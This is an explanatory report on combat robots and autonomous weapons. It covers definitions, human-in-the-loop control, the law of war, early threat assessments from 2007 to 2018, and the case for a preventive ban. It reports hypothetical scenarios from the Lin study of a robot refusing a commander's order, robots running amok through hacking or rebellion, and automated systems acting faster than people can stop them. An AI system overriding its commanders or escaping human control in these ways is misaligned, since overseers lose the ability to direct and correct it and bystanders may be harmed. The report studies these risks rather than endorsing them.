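# Combat Robots and the Foreseeable Threats of Autonomous Weapons

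## Combat robots, autonomy and the law they must meet

A combat robot is an armed machine that senses its surroundings, processes what it senses and acts on the result, with or without a remote operator. An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action once a person has activated it. The two classes partly overlap. A small tracked vehicle with a machine gun that a soldier fires by radio is a combat robot but not an autonomous weapon, while a flying munition that hunts for radar stations by itself is both.

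Armies and navies have had weapons that can attack on their own for decades, mostly to shoot down missiles and aircraft. The debate about them only took shape between about 2007 and 2018, when roboticists, philosophers, lawyers and arms-control analysts tried to predict how armed robots would affect war. Some concluded that states should prohibit autonomous weapons before they spread, while others held that the existing law of war, properly applied, was enough. Governments have discussed the matter since 2013 under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). In November 2026 they agreed to continue talks but made no firm commitment to rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

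### What counts as a robot, and what counts as autonomous

In *Autonomous Military Robotics*, a study for the US Office of Naval Research, Lin, Bekey and Abney (2008) defined a robot as a powered machine that senses, thinks and acts. They used "thinks" to mean that the machine can make some choices about how to act without an outside controller, enough to give "an appearance of deliberative thought". They wanted the word to mean more than processing data, which any laptop does, without claiming that a machine understands anything.

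Their borderline cases explain the definition better than its wording does. A landmine senses weight and acts by exploding, but it is not a robot because only a switch connects the two. If it counted, a tripwire would too. A remote-controlled toy car is not a robot either, because it depends on the child at every moment. The Predator, the missile-carrying aircraft that American crews flew by satellite from Nevada, is a robot because it could steer itself to a set of coordinates, although a person made the decision to fire. A robot does not have to travel, so a gun fixed to a ship's deck qualifies if it can turn and aim.

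Lin and colleagues defined autonomy as the capacity of a machine, once activated, to work in the real world for long periods without outside control, at least in some areas of its operation. They did not count the programmer as outside control, since otherwise no machine could ever be autonomous. An autonomous machine in this sense may therefore be entirely predictable. They also considered a measure that the defence researcher Patrick Hew had proposed in 2007, the time a machine can run before it must check back with a human. A landmine has infinite autonomy on that scale. Lin and colleagues set the measure aside because they thought the ethical trouble comes from choices that nobody foresaw. Unlike their definition, though, Hew's scale captures how long a weapon stays dangerous after a person last made a decision about it.

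The important phrase in the 2008 definition is "at least in some areas of operation", because a machine can steer itself and still leave every shot to a soldier. Boulanin and Verbruggen (2017) based their whole method on this point in *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a survey for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. They argued that calling a machine autonomous is so imprecise that it means little, because the risk depends on which tasks the machine performs alone. Automatic target selection causes more concern than automatic landing, which troubles few people. One study they cite found that unmanned aircraft had fewer accidents when software landed them than when a remote pilot did.

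Their dataset covered 381 military systems, and 154 of those had some autonomy in targeting, which can mean anything from tracking an object to firing at it. In 50 of the 154, the software only advised a person, who decided whether to attack. Another 49, fewer than a third, were known to be able to attack without a person's direct involvement. Open sources did not show whether 31 more could do so. The remaining 24 were surveillance machines, all but one of them known to be unarmed.

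Definitions of autonomous weapons differ mainly in how capable the machine must be. A 2012 US Department of Defense directive counted a weapon as autonomous if it could only select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the humanitarian law of war, likewise defines autonomous weapons by the "critical functions" of selecting and attacking targets. The British definition of 2017 required a system to be able to understand "higher-level intent and direction". Hardly any weapon then in service could have met that standard, so a government that adopts it can oppose autonomous weapons without giving up any of its own weapons.

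The UN negotiators have stayed closer to the American and Red Cross wording. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the working draft of the CCW's expert group, describes a combination of weapons and other components that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. An earlier draft had only "select and engage", and Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* records a long dispute over the extra verb. The addition matters because if a weapon must do everything on the list to meet the definition, each new verb excludes some weapons. In 2026 the group's chair ruled out one such exclusion, explaining, according to a UN transcript, that a weapon still counts if people give it only a class of targets and the system determines which objects within that class to engage.

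### In, on and out of the loop

Weapons are often described by how much control a person has over their attacks, in terms that Human Rights Watch, which coordinated the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, popularised in 2012. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack. With a human on the loop, the weapon can attack by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, the weapon can attack without a person approving the attack or watching to stop it.

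SWORDS, an American ground robot used in the Iraq war, had a human in the loop. *Military Robots and the Laws of War* (Singer, 2009) describes it as a bomb-disposal robot with its gripping arm replaced by a gun mount, which could hold a rifle, a heavy machine gun or a rocket launcher. A soldier at a safe distance drove it by radio or fibre-optic cable, watched through its five cameras and fired the weapon. One soldier said the cameras could show whether a man's rifle was set to "safe". Accounts agree that the soldier controlled the trigger but differ on how much the robot did alone. Lin and colleagues wrote that it could navigate by satellite towards a chosen point, whereas Singer wrote that it had very limited intelligence. If Singer is right, SWORDS barely meets the 2008 definition of a robot.

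The US Navy's Phalanx is a rapid-fire gun that protects a ship from missiles that have got past its other defences. Its radar finds an approaching object, and its computer then applies a few simple tests, according to Boulanin and Verbruggen: whether the object is getting closer, whether its present path will hit the ship, and whether its speed lies within limits that the crew can adjust. If the object passes, the gun fires, and the radar checks whether the target is destroyed. The commander is "on the loop", switching the system on and able to halt it, but does not approve each burst, because a missile may arrive before anyone could. The later demand for "meaningful human control" reflects doubt that an operator with a few seconds to react controls very much.

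The Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition, works with a human out of the loop, meaning that nobody confirms the target before it attacks. A loitering munition is a cross between a missile and a drone. It circles over an area until it finds a target, then dives and explodes. The Harpy flies to an area its operators have chosen, switches on a seeker that detects radar signals, and attacks a radar it finds there. In 2017, Boulanin and Verbruggen counted only four loitering munitions in service that could find and attack targets without human involvement. All four were Israeli, and three also had a mode that kept a person in the loop. Germany, Britain and the United States had each started developing similar weapons but cancelled them, partly because of controversy over letting a machine choose the target.

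Even with the Harpy, people decide in advance where it may search and what kind of object it may strike. But they give up the chance to judge whether a particular radar should be struck at a particular moment, given whatever is next to it.

The labels describe a way of using a weapon more than the weapon itself. For example, DODAAM first designed its Super aEgis II, a South Korean sentry gun, to carry out every step alone. Prospective buyers worried about mistakes, so the company revised it to offer all three modes. The most restrictive requires an operator to enter a password before the gun can fire. According to DODAAM, every customer chose that mode, though the other two remained available on the same gun.

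### How fast the robots came

The early writers had reason to hurry. American forces took no ground robots into Iraq when they invaded in 2003. Singer counted 150 there by the end of 2004 and 2,400 a year later, and put the number at about 12,000, of nearly two dozen types, by the end of 2008. The last figure is less certain, because *Robots at War* (2009), an excerpt from Singer's own book in The Wilson Quarterly, gives it as a projection of how high the number might go. Even half that number would have been a fortyfold increase in four years.

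Nearly all of these machines appear to have been unarmed. Singer gives no count of the armed ones, but the robots he describes in large numbers carried cameras and grippers. Roadside bombs caused about 40 per cent of American deaths in Iraq, and the two most common bomb-disposal robots, the PackBot and the Talon, let soldiers examine and dismantle bombs from a distance. Nearly two thousand Talons were in the field by 2008. The armed robot that drew attention was SWORDS, which was built on the Talon's chassis.

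But the first ground robot to injure or kill anyone in Iraq was the MARCBOT, a $5,000 scouting machine that looked like a toy truck. One American unit fixed anti-personnel mines to its MARCBOTs and sent them down alleys where insurgents might be waiting. Because the MARCBOT was not ordered or designed as an armed robot, a count of combat robots taken from procurement lists would have missed it.

The number of drones grew just as steeply, from a handful supporting the 2003 invasion to more than 5,300 in the American inventory by early 2009. In 2000, Congress had set a goal that a third of deep-strike aircraft be unmanned by 2010 and a third of ground combat vehicles by 2015. But Lin and colleagues noticed that the Pentagon's 2007 long-range plan for unmanned systems did not contain the word "ethics". They wrote their study partly to fill that gap, and listed concerns ranging from malfunction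 to unclear responsibility.

### Two bodies of law

Lawyers separate the law on going to war from the law on conduct in war. The first, *jus ad bellum*, governs whether a state may use force. The UN Charter of 1945 forbids the use of force except in self-defence or when the UN has authorised it. The second, *jus in bello*, is another name for international humanitarian law. The ICRC (2017) explains that it applies to every warring party, whatever the reasons for the conflict or the justice of the cause. Lin and colleagues illustrate the separation with the My Lai massacre of 1968, in which American soldiers killed Vietnamese villagers. A soldier who took part was guilty of a war crime whether or not the United States was right to be fighting in Vietnam.

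The debate over combat robots involves both the law on starting a war and the separate law on conduct in war. A robot that never hit a civilian would satisfy the law on conduct, but it might still tempt a government into a war it had no right to start. Evidence about accuracy cannot settle that worry. A government with a good cause must still meet the law on conduct, so its cause cannot excuse a weapon that hits the wrong people.

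Distinction and proportionality are among the rules of conduct that matter most for targeting. Distinction requires a force to direct its attacks only at combatants and military objectives, so it may fire on a tank but not on a school bus. The rule also protects fighters who are out of the fight, so a soldier who has dropped his rifle and raised his hands is no longer a lawful target. Proportionality forbids an attack on a lawful target if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. For example, a commander may not bring down a full apartment block to kill one sniper on its roof.

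Precaution is the duty to take feasible steps, before and during an attack, to verify the target and spare civilians. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries troops for a time and then goes back to carrying ordinary passengers. The bus was a military objective while it carried troops, but an attacker who strikes later must check whether it still is, and call off the strike if it is not. Because the bus looks the same both times, this case is harder for a machine that recognises targets by shape than telling a tank from a school bus.

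All these duties fall on states and people, so a commander who sends out a machine can breach the law of war, but the machine itself can no more do so than a rifle can.

Before a new weapon reaches the battlefield, Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, also requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts it to determine whether its use would break international law "in some or all circumstances" (quoted in *The development of new anti-personnel weapons*, 2017). A weapon fails outright if nobody can direct it at a specific military objective. A reviewer of the Harpy, for example, would want to know whether its seeker can distinguish an air-defence radar from a civilian airport's radar.

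The words "some or all" mean that the answer may depend on the place. Phalanx endangers few bystanders on the open sea. The US Army also deployed a land version in Iraq to shoot down rockets and mortar rounds, and Lin and colleagues noted that fragments of a destroyed rocket could fall on civilians nearby. According to Boulanin and Verbruggen, the land version can engage only incoming projectiles, while the ship's gun can also engage fast attack boats. They attribute this difference to the greater risk of wrongful hits on land.

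Most states are party to the Protocol. The United States, which fielded both SWORDS and Phalanx, has signed but never ratified it. The ICRC argues in its guide to such reviews that every state has an interest in carrying them out. The article prescribes no procedure, so each government decides for itself how many trials a weapon needs, in what weather and against what background.

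## The threats named in early assessments, 2007 to 2018

The 2008 study by Lin and colleagues, an ethics group at California Polytechnic State University, has the longest early list of what could go wrong with armed robots. The US Navy funded their work. They wrote that they wanted to help guide research on such machines responsibly, not encumber it. They feared that if the armed forces ignored the risks, or waited until the public objected, a backlash would stall the research, as had happened with genetically modified food.

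Lin and colleagues leaned towards going ahead. They considered the precautionary principle, under which research would slow or stop until someone had dealt with the possible catastrophes, but put it aside because many of the dangers did not look imminent. They also included an objection to their own work from Noel Sharkey, a professor of artificial intelligence and robotics at the University of Sheffield, who had warned that the military might use ethicists' research to justify proceeding without reducing any of the risks. Lin and colleagues answered that outsiders would easily notice if a defence organisation ignored its advisers, but conceded that by then it could be too late for the people harmed.

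### The Navy study's list

Lin and colleagues described 24 problems and sorted them into six groups: legal, just-war, technical, human-robot, societal and other. They gave no probabilities and did not rank the problems, though they called the problem of telling lawful from unlawful targets one of the most urgent.

The main legal problem was who would answer for an unlawful killing, since the blame might fall on anyone from the designer to the field commander. A less familiar problem was that a robot might refuse orders. In one example, a commander orders a robot to attack a house where insurgents are hiding. The robot's sensors detect many children through the walls, and because it is programmed to minimise civilian casualties, it refuses. The robot may have better information than the officer. But an army depends on obedience to lawful orders, and human soldiers might claim the same freedom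 to refuse. Better engineering would not remove the problem, because the robot is working as its designers intended.

The just-war group concerned the rules on starting and fighting wars. One worry was that robots would make war easier to start. Another was a conflict between supervision and speed. The law of war and a force's rules of engagement, its orders on when to shoot, generally require human "eyes on target" during an attack, but an army may want a robot precisely because it reacts faster than any person who could watch it. The rules are also too vague to program as written. A soldier told to keep civilian harm low uses judgement, but a robot may need a number. Since the rules set no limit, someone would have to decide in advance whether it may kill five civilians to reach one high-ranking fighter.

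Technical threats were the largest group. Much of this group follows from what Lin and colleagues called the first-generation problem, which is that nobody knows exactly which mistakes a new weapon will make until it has made them. Makers of internet software can release a patch when an error appears, but an error in an armed robot may kill someone before it can be fixed. Lin and colleagues wanted a great deal of testing before any robot came near civilians, but they said testing can't find every fault, because a test range is simpler than a battlefield and a program of millions of lines can reach more states than anyone can try. Robots that learn from experience are even harder to predict, because their designers don't know in advance what they will learn. If the designers did know, they could program it in from the start.

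Lin and colleagues grouped capture and hacking with robot rebellion under the heading of robots "running amok". They thought self-copying, rebellious robots were a remote prospect but hacking was a near-term one. Enemies have always turned captured weapons on their former owners. A captured tank needs a crew, but an enemy could reprogram a captured autonomous robot and send it straight back without one. The obvious safeguard is a switch that shuts the robot down remotely, but an enemy who learned how to trigger the switch could disable the robots at will.

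The roboticist Ronald Arkin had argued that robots could be slower to shoot than soldiers because they have no instinct to preserve themselves. Lin and colleagues pointed out that an enemy can trap a robot that holds its fire and recover it intact, which rarely happens with an aircraft. Making a robot reluctant to shoot in order to protect bystanders therefore also makes it easier to capture, and they expected some compromise between protecting bystanders and preventing capture.

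Unauthorised override means that a rogue officer takes control of the weapon or bypasses its safeguards. Lin and colleagues compared it to the same fear about nuclear weapons and did not consider it specific to robots. Preventing it requires reliable officers, technical locks, and procedures that stop one person from acting alone.

Lin and colleagues feared that high-speed unmanned aircraft could act too fast for people to stop them, and compared the danger to a power grid failure. In the summer of 2003, a single fallen tree set off computer-initiated blackouts across the eastern United States and Canada. Tens of millions of customers lost power, and engineers had almost no time to intervene, though the repair should have been simple. A similar chain of events involving military aircraft could be deadly. The military risk is also harder to test for, and therefore worse, because one operator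 can, at least in principle, test a whole power grid, while no one can rehearse how two hostile armies' software will interact. PIR Center's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems in the Context of Multinational Disarmament* quotes statements from 2013 and 2015 in which more than 270 engineers, roboticists and computing experts from 37 countries warned that opposing forces' algorithms could interact unpredictably and start or escalate a conflict.

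The human-robot problems concerned the people around the machine. A robot that records everything and reports it to headquarters might discourage war crimes, but it might also erode trust within a squad, even when a situation is unclear and the soldiers have done nothing wrong. Robots on patrol in an occupied city might also lose the occupier the goodwill it needs for a lasting peace. The main societal problem was that the weapons would spread. Lin and colleagues expected other countries to copy them sooner or later, and any robot captured whole would help. They also expected enemies who could not match the robots to turn to more desperate methods, such as attacking civilians at home or trying harder to acquire nuclear or biological weapons.

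Some of the early fears about combat robots rested on accidents that had already happened. In October 2007, a semi-autonomous anti-aircraft cannon malfunctioned in South Africa, killing nine South African soldiers and wounding 14. In April 2008, reports circulated that the US Army had grounded its SWORDS robots in Iraq because they had aimed their guns at friendly soldiers without a command. According to later reports, this was untrue, but the robots had malfunctioned during development. These cases support the fear of malfunction, but Lin and colleagues had only analogies and hypothetical scenarios for overrides, refused orders and hacked combat robots.

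### Noel Sharkey's warnings

Sharkey had warned publicly about autonomous weapons more than a year before the Navy study appeared. In August 2007 he wrote in *The Guardian* that armies were about to let machines "not bright enough to be called stupid" make decisions about human life, according to The Kurzweil Library's *Robot wars are a reality* (2007). The first armed ground robots had just reached Iraq. Soldiers controlled the robots' guns, but Sharkey thought full autonomy was high on the American military agenda, and he called for international legislation before it arrived.

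Sharkey's argument applied even to unsophisticated robots. Robots were getting cheaper and easier to build, so many countries and groups could soon have them, while the software that would have to judge targets remained poor. In a keynote speech to the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, in February 2008, he added terrorists to the list of likely users. Times Higher Education reported him as saying that, with ready-made components on sale to hobbyists, "it wouldn't require a lot of skill" to make an autonomous robot weapon. Lin and colleagues had worried mainly that enemies would capture or copy advanced American robots. The terrorists Sharkey described would not need to, because a crude weapon that cannot spare civilians is good enough for someone who wants to kill them.

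In an article for the winter 2008 newsletter of Scientists for Global Responsibility, Sharkey objected to autonomous robots under the laws of war. He argued that they are not under the control of the chain of command, that they cannot reliably tell combatants from non-combatants, and that there is no quantity they could measure to find out whether suffering is disproportionate. The first objection is the weakest, because a commander who sends a robot to a chosen area for a chosen purpose does exercise some control over it, and Sharkey did not say how much would be enough. The proportionality objection is harder to answer with better engineering, because more computing power would not help if Sharkey is right that there is nothing to measure.

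The US Army was considering an "artificial conscience", software that would let a robot make ethical decisions about lethal force. Sharkey doubted that it would work but expected military public relations to use the idea. Officials could argue that the army might as well deploy current robots because discriminating ones would soon exist. He also expected autonomous weapons to arrive piecemeal and with little warning, so that no single decision would alert the public.

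In *Cassandra or False Prophet of Doom*, Sharkey (2008) thought the military might let unmanned systems make their own lethal decisions in the "near- to mid-term future". The Engineer's *The art of war* reports his belief that AI was 50 years away from reliably distinguishing friend from foe. These estimates explain his urgency, because he expected armies to hand over the decision decades before machines could make it well. For the same reason, he proposed a global ban that would last until the machines could comply with the laws of war, according to Scientific American.

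The 50-year figure is difficult to check because "reliably" could mean many things. *Scientific American* illustrated the state of the art by noting that computers could not pick a cow out of a barnyard scene. Image-recognition software could do that within a few years, but recognising an animal is easier than recognising a fighter dressed as a farmer, so this progress does not show that Sharkey was wrong about soldiers.

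### The Moscow round table

By 2016 diplomats had joined the discussion. That year the PIR Center, a Moscow arms control institute, published a round table, "Combat robots: threats accounted for or unforeseen?", in its journal *Security Index*. Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at the centre, moderated the discussion among six experts. The same seven people had met on a conference panel in Moscow on 29 September 2016, so the printed text probably grew out of that meeting. The meeting was the first international event in Russia to discuss autonomous weapons, according to Russia Confidential's *New Agenda for the 21st Century* (2016).

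The speakers disagreed about whether autonomous weapons already existed. Andrey Grebenshchikov of the Russian foreign ministry said that nobody had built a working one and that many delegations had only a vague idea of what one would look like. Gilles Giacca, a legal adviser to the ICRC, said that they already existed in various forms. Much of the disagreement was over definitions. The ICRC's definition includes some missile defences, whereas Mary Wareham, who coordinated the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, reserved the term for future weapons without meaningful human control.

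Wareham (2016), in *Presentation to PIR Center Conference on Emerging Technologies*, called existing loitering munitions and sentry guns "precursors" because a person was still in or on the loop. But the Harpy, a loitering munition, works with a human out of the loop. The distinction between precursors and autonomous weapons still mattered to the campaign, which wanted a ban that states could adopt before anyone had such weapons to give up.

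Albert Yefimov, who headed the robotics centre of Russia's Skolkovo Foundation, thought the fears somewhat premature. According to PIR Center's *Unrecognized threats of military robots* (2017), he said that, given the state of AI at the time, it was hard even to imagine killer robots that could choose their own targets. He had made a similar case that spring in an article with Kozyulin. According to PIR Center's *Vadim Kozyulin and Albert Efimov on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2016), the article argued that robots could not make complex decisions or adapt to the unforeseen, but could save soldiers' lives and might reduce harm to bystanders. At the conference, Yefimov went further and called the whole problem of handing critical functions to machines contrived, because a human would always be at the centre of the decision. Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Moscow contemplates robot arms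 control* (2016) reports that he was the only speaker to oppose a ban.

One of Yefimov's reasons was that modern electronic warfare easily disables autonomous systems. But jamming does even more damage to a remotely controlled robot, because it cuts the link to the operator. An army whose drones keep losing that link therefore has a strong motive to let them finish the attack alone. His other reason, that AI was too limited, holds only if armies wait for capable machines, and Sharkey doubted that they would.

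Wareham wanted states to negotiate a preventive ban on developing, producing and using fully autonomous weapons, by requiring meaningful human control over each attack. Like the Navy study, she warned of unlawful attacks and missing accountability. She added that machines lack the empathy that can stop a soldier from killing, and that letting a machine decide who dies violates human dignity. Most governments said they had no plans to build such weapons, but she thought those promises would not hold once one government believed its rival was building them. She told The Moscow Times (2014) that the general forecast in 2012 had put the first killer robots 20 to 30 years away, but that campaigners had since come to think they might arrive sooner.

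According to the PIR Center summary, Giacca complained that the discussion left out full autonomy and that people were still debating whether a human operator controlled the system from a distance. A remotely piloted drone raises serious questions, but a person chooses its targets. Giacca wanted states to ask what losing human control over the use of force would mean, and he saw no guarantee that armies would keep enough control over the systems they were developing.

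Grebenshchikov doubted that new law was necessary. He said that international humanitarian law, if states strictly observed it, already placed some restrictions on developing and using such weapons, and he cited the rules on distinction, proportionality and precaution in Additional Protocol I of 1977. He also raised practical objections, saying that civilian and military autonomy are difficult to separate and that Russia wanted a working definition before any negotiation. Russia had sounded more alarmed in 2013, when, as Wareham reminded her audience, its delegation told the UN Human Rights Council that such machines could "significantly undermine" the ability of the international legal system to maintain minimal order.

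Song Xinping, a professor at a Chinese military academy who gave his personal views, relied on two of the same rules. He said that some autonomous systems would violate distinction, partly because they are so lethal, and that some could cause destruction so large and lasting that it would breach proportionality. Sharkey feared that a robot would misjudge what it saw, while Song's examples concern how much the weapon destroys, and a large enough bomb has the same problem when a person controls it. Song therefore wanted to grade systems by lethal power and role as well as by autonomy.

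Thomas Grant, a lawyer at the University of Cambridge, explained how the law's treatment of new technology had changed, without taking a side on a ban. In the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, states only reserved the right to consider future inventions, whereas Article 36 of the 1977 Protocol requires them to review new weapons. Grant also cited a dispute between Australia and Japan over "scientific" whaling, in which an international court ruled that a licence to kill whales could not depend on national definitions alone. If courts reasoned the same way about weapons, a government could not escape a rule on autonomy by defining the word to suit itself.

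### Kozyulin's three groups of threats

Two years after moderating the panel, Kozyulin published his own classification of threats. Those in the first group come from removing people from the decision to use a weapon. He said that campaigners and scientists had raised most of these: breaches of humanitarian law, the lack of anyone to hold liable, and the lack of sympathy to restrain killing. He did not accept that they exposed gaps in the law that states must fill at once, a position close to Grebenshchikov's.

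Kozyulin's second group of threats concerns strategic stability, which the Soviet Union and the United States defined in 1990 as a relationship in which neither power has an incentive to strike first. Stability can fail in a crisis, when one side thinks it must attack before it loses the chance, or over years, when each side builds more weapons because the other does. Kozyulin argued that military AI could cause both kinds of failure. Accurate conventional weapons and cyberattacks can do what once required nuclear weapons, so more countries can threaten a crippling blow, and drone technology spreads easily to states and armed groups. Several of his examples, such as hypersonic missiles and a new precision nuclear bomb, are dangerous without autonomy, so they are better evidence that new weapons in general are destabilising than that autonomous weapons are.

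The third group of threats concerns time. Machines assess a situation faster than people, so commanders come to rely on them, first to sort the data and then to suggest what to do. Kozyulin pointed to American programmes such as Maven, which processed intelligence data, and COMPASS, which analysed behaviour in the "grey zone" between peace and war. He feared that people would end up with a single button for approving machines' decisions, without being able to learn how neural networks had reached them. A human would still be in the loop but would have no time to disagree. However, he noted that satellites and sensors had made the world more transparent and could reveal threats earlier.

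This last group widened the debate beyond armed robots. Lin and colleagues had imagined a fast machine that nobody could stop, whereas Kozyulin imagined a leader who could stop it but had no basis for doing so. He now thinks this has partly happened. He told a seminar that people already carry out commands from AI (PIR Center, 2026). He also said that a ban on autonomous weapons is impossible, that such weapons can comply with humanitarian law, and that only people are responsible for their killings.

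### The forecasts side by side

Few forecasters attached dates to their warnings, and some were describing things they thought had already begun.

| Threat | Mechanism | Who named it | How soon they expected it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlawful attacks | The machine cannot tell fighters from civilians or weigh the harm | Lin and colleagues, Sharkey, Wareham, Song | Sharkey: lethal autonomy in the near to mid term, reliable recognition in about 50 years |
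| First-generation errors | Faults escape testing and appear in combat | Lin and colleagues | With the first models in the field |
| Capture and hacking | An enemy reprograms the robot or triggers its off switch | Lin and colleagues | Hacking in the near term |
| Unauthorised override | A rogue officer bypasses the safeguards | Lin and colleagues | No date |
| Refusal of orders | The robot's rules or sensors conflict with a command | Lin and colleagues | No date |
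| Events too fast to stop | Automatic reactions set each other off | Lin and colleagues; more than 270 experts in 2013 and 2015 | No date |
| Nobody responsible | Blame spreads among designers, commanders and makers | Lin and colleagues, Sharkey, Wareham | Wareham: with the first fully autonomous weapons, perhaps sooner than 2032 |
| Easier wars | Fewer of a state's own soldiers are at risk | Lin and colleagues | No date |
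| Arms race and spread | Prices fall and rivals copy each other | Sharkey, Lin and colleagues, Kozyulin | Sharkey: "soon" in 2007, already beginning in 2008 |
| Terrorist use | Amateurs build crude weapons from parts on sale | Sharkey | Possible with the parts of 2008 |
| Strategic instability | New weapons create incentives to strike first | Kozyulin | Over the coming decades |
| Too little time to decide | Leaders approve what software proposes | Kozyulin | Programmes under way in 2018 |

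### Two forecasts with dates

Congress's defence law of 2000 set targets for a third of deep-strike aircraft to be unmanned by 2010 and a third of ground combat vehicles by 2015. Lin and colleagues feared that these deadlines would push the armed forces to field badly designed robots. But the machines only had to be remotely controlled, so the military could have met both targets without any autonomous weapons.

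It met neither. In 2010 crews still flew the American bombers that strike deep inside enemy territory. The armed drones of the time, the Predator and the Reaper, were slow and could survive only where the enemy had weak air defences. Kozyulin counted more than 20,000 American unmanned vehicles in 2018, but only several hundred were strike drones.

The gap was wider on the ground, where soldiers still drove the Army's tanks and infantry fighting vehicles in 2015. Much of the hope had rested on Future Combat Systems, a programme that was to produce a "robot army" ready for deployment by 2012, according to *Killer Robots* (Sparrow, 2007). The Pentagon cancelled it in 2009.

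That same year John Pike, who directed the defence-information website GlobalSecurity.org, predicted that the US Army would have autonomous armed robots within a decade. He meant robots that would fight in place of infantry, and by 2019 the Army had fielded none that chose their own targets. On a broader definition of a robot, the Army already had one when he made the prediction, because the land version of Phalanx it had used in Iraq fires by itself.

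The forecasts focused on the wrong army. *Lethal autonomous weapon systems* (Creutz, 2026) identifies the wars in Ukraine and Gaza as the testing grounds where automated warfare is becoming normal.

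## The case for prohibiting autonomous weapons in advance

Campaigners for a ban only had to show that the law should come before autonomous weapons, whenever those weapons might arrive. In 2009, Noel Sharkey founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control with the philosophers Peter Asaro and Robert Sparrow and the physicist Jürgen Altmann. Altmann had long argued for "preventive arms control", in which states assess a military technology early and limit it before anyone deploys it. Asaro argued in 2012 that the rights to life and due process create a duty never to give a machine the authority to start using lethal force.

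Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic published *Losing Humanity* in November 2012, and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots began in April 2013. Human Rights Watch's *Making the Case* (2016) defends a ban in advance in detail and replies to 16 objections. It calls for the same ban that Wareham proposed in Moscow, which would cover the development, production and use of fully autonomous weapons.

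Early on, Sharkey proposed a ban that would last only until machines could obey the laws of war. Human Rights Watch later called for a permanent one, because it believed that some objections would remain however good the machines became.

### The precautionary argument

Lin and colleagues set the precautionary principle aside because many of the dangers did not look imminent. Human Rights Watch thinks it will be too late by the time they are. The organization takes the principle from the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, which says that a lack of full scientific certainty does not justify postponing cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage.

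The argument begins with the grave harm autonomous weapons could do. They might kill civilians unlawfully or set off an arms race. They would also suit a dictator, who would no longer have to worry that soldiers might refuse to fire on their own people. The harm would also be hard to reverse, because a government that has spent heavily on a weapon is reluctant to give it up, especially if a rival has it too.

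Defenders of autonomous weapons cannot prove that better engineering would remove these dangers, and Human Rights Watch concedes that there is no proof that it would not. The precautionary principle counts this uncertainty against the weapons, rather than letting governments carry on until someone settles the question. The ban also has to come before the evidence because, given the first-generation problem, some of that evidence would come from harm to civilians.

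Human Rights Watch rejects the milder option of allowing the weapons only in safe places, such as deserts or the deep sea. It cites cluster munitions, which scatter many small explosives over an area. Defenders said armies could lawfully drop them on a military target in an empty desert, but armies used them in populated areas of Iraq in 2003 and Lebanon in 2006. No treaty at the time confined cluster munitions to deserts, however, so the example doesn't show that armies would break such a limit. The Phalanx gun is slight evidence on the other side, because the version the US Army used on land in Iraq could engage fewer kinds of target than the version on ships.

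The weakest step in the argument is its estimate of cost. The Rio principle covers only cost-effective measures, and Human Rights Watch counts only the expense of negotiating and carrying out a treaty, which is small. It leaves out the lives that a more accurate machine might have saved, which may be the largest loss from a ban. Human Rights Watch does argue elsewhere that remotely operated weapons already offer much of the same precision and keep soldiers out of danger. This is a good answer as long as an enemy does not jam the signal. *Stopping 'Killer Robots'* (Sauer, 2016) lists not needing a vulnerable communication link among the main attractions of autonomy.

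Sauer, a German political scientist who favours a ban, also argues that it would serve states' own interests. If nobody has the weapons yet and states can verify the ban, no state loses an advantage, and each saves the money it would have spent on keeping up with the others.

### Lasers and landmines

Two earlier treaties are a rough test of whether a ban has to precede deployment. States banned blinding lasers in 1995, before any army had deployed them, and anti-personnel landmines in 1997, after decades of use.

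The laser ban, a protocol to the CCW, took less than two years to negotiate, as Wareham told her Moscow audience. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) ranks it among the most successful agreements of its kind, along with the renunciation of certain exploding bullets in 1868. In the ICRC's view, full compliance was possible because nobody had fielded the weapons. At the first CCW meeting on autonomous weapons, a UN official told diplomats that the laser ban "serves as an example to be followed again", Arab News reported.

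However, blinding lasers were easier to give up than autonomous weapons. Sauer concedes that the precedent "carries only so far", because autonomy is worth much more to armies and many universities and companies are developing it for civilian purposes. States also gave up only one use of lasers and could still develop them for use against equipment. The protocol prohibits the use and transfer of blinding lasers but not their development or production, so Human Rights Watch was asking for a broader ban than the one it used as a model.

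Landmines are a closer comparison in one respect, which is that a person lays the mine but a sensor triggers it. The ICRC therefore regards a mine that explodes on contact as a rudimentary autonomous weapon. States first tried to regulate mines through a 1980 CCW protocol, and a stricter version in 1996 added fencing, monitoring and limits on how long a mine could stay live. Most states still thought this too weak for anti-personnel mines. Canada and other governments left the CCW process and worked with campaigners on a treaty banning these mines completely, which they concluded in 1997.

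The number of mine victims then fell enormously, according to the ICRC, so a ban can work even after armies depend on a weapon. But the mine ban came too late for the people mines had already killed or maimed, and it remains incomplete because some military powers will not give up mines before their potential enemies do. In 2025, five members that border Russia (Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland) also gave notice that they would leave the treaty.

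The two cases fit the claim that an early ban is easier to obtain and keep, but they cannot prove it. Blinding lasers were both new and of limited military value, and either fact might explain why states gave them up so readily.

### The dignity argument

The dignity argument is meant to hold even if autonomous weapons killed fewer people than soldiers do. Human Rights Watch argues that taking a life is so grave that whoever decides to do it must understand what a life is worth and what its loss means. A machine understands neither, so it wrongs anyone it kills, including an enemy soldier whom the law allows an army to kill. Christof Heyns, then the UN's investigator of unlawful killings, wrote in 2013 that "machines lack morality and mortality" and should therefore not have power of life and death over people. He thought that if autonomous weapons were morally unacceptable, no level of technical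 competence could justify using them.

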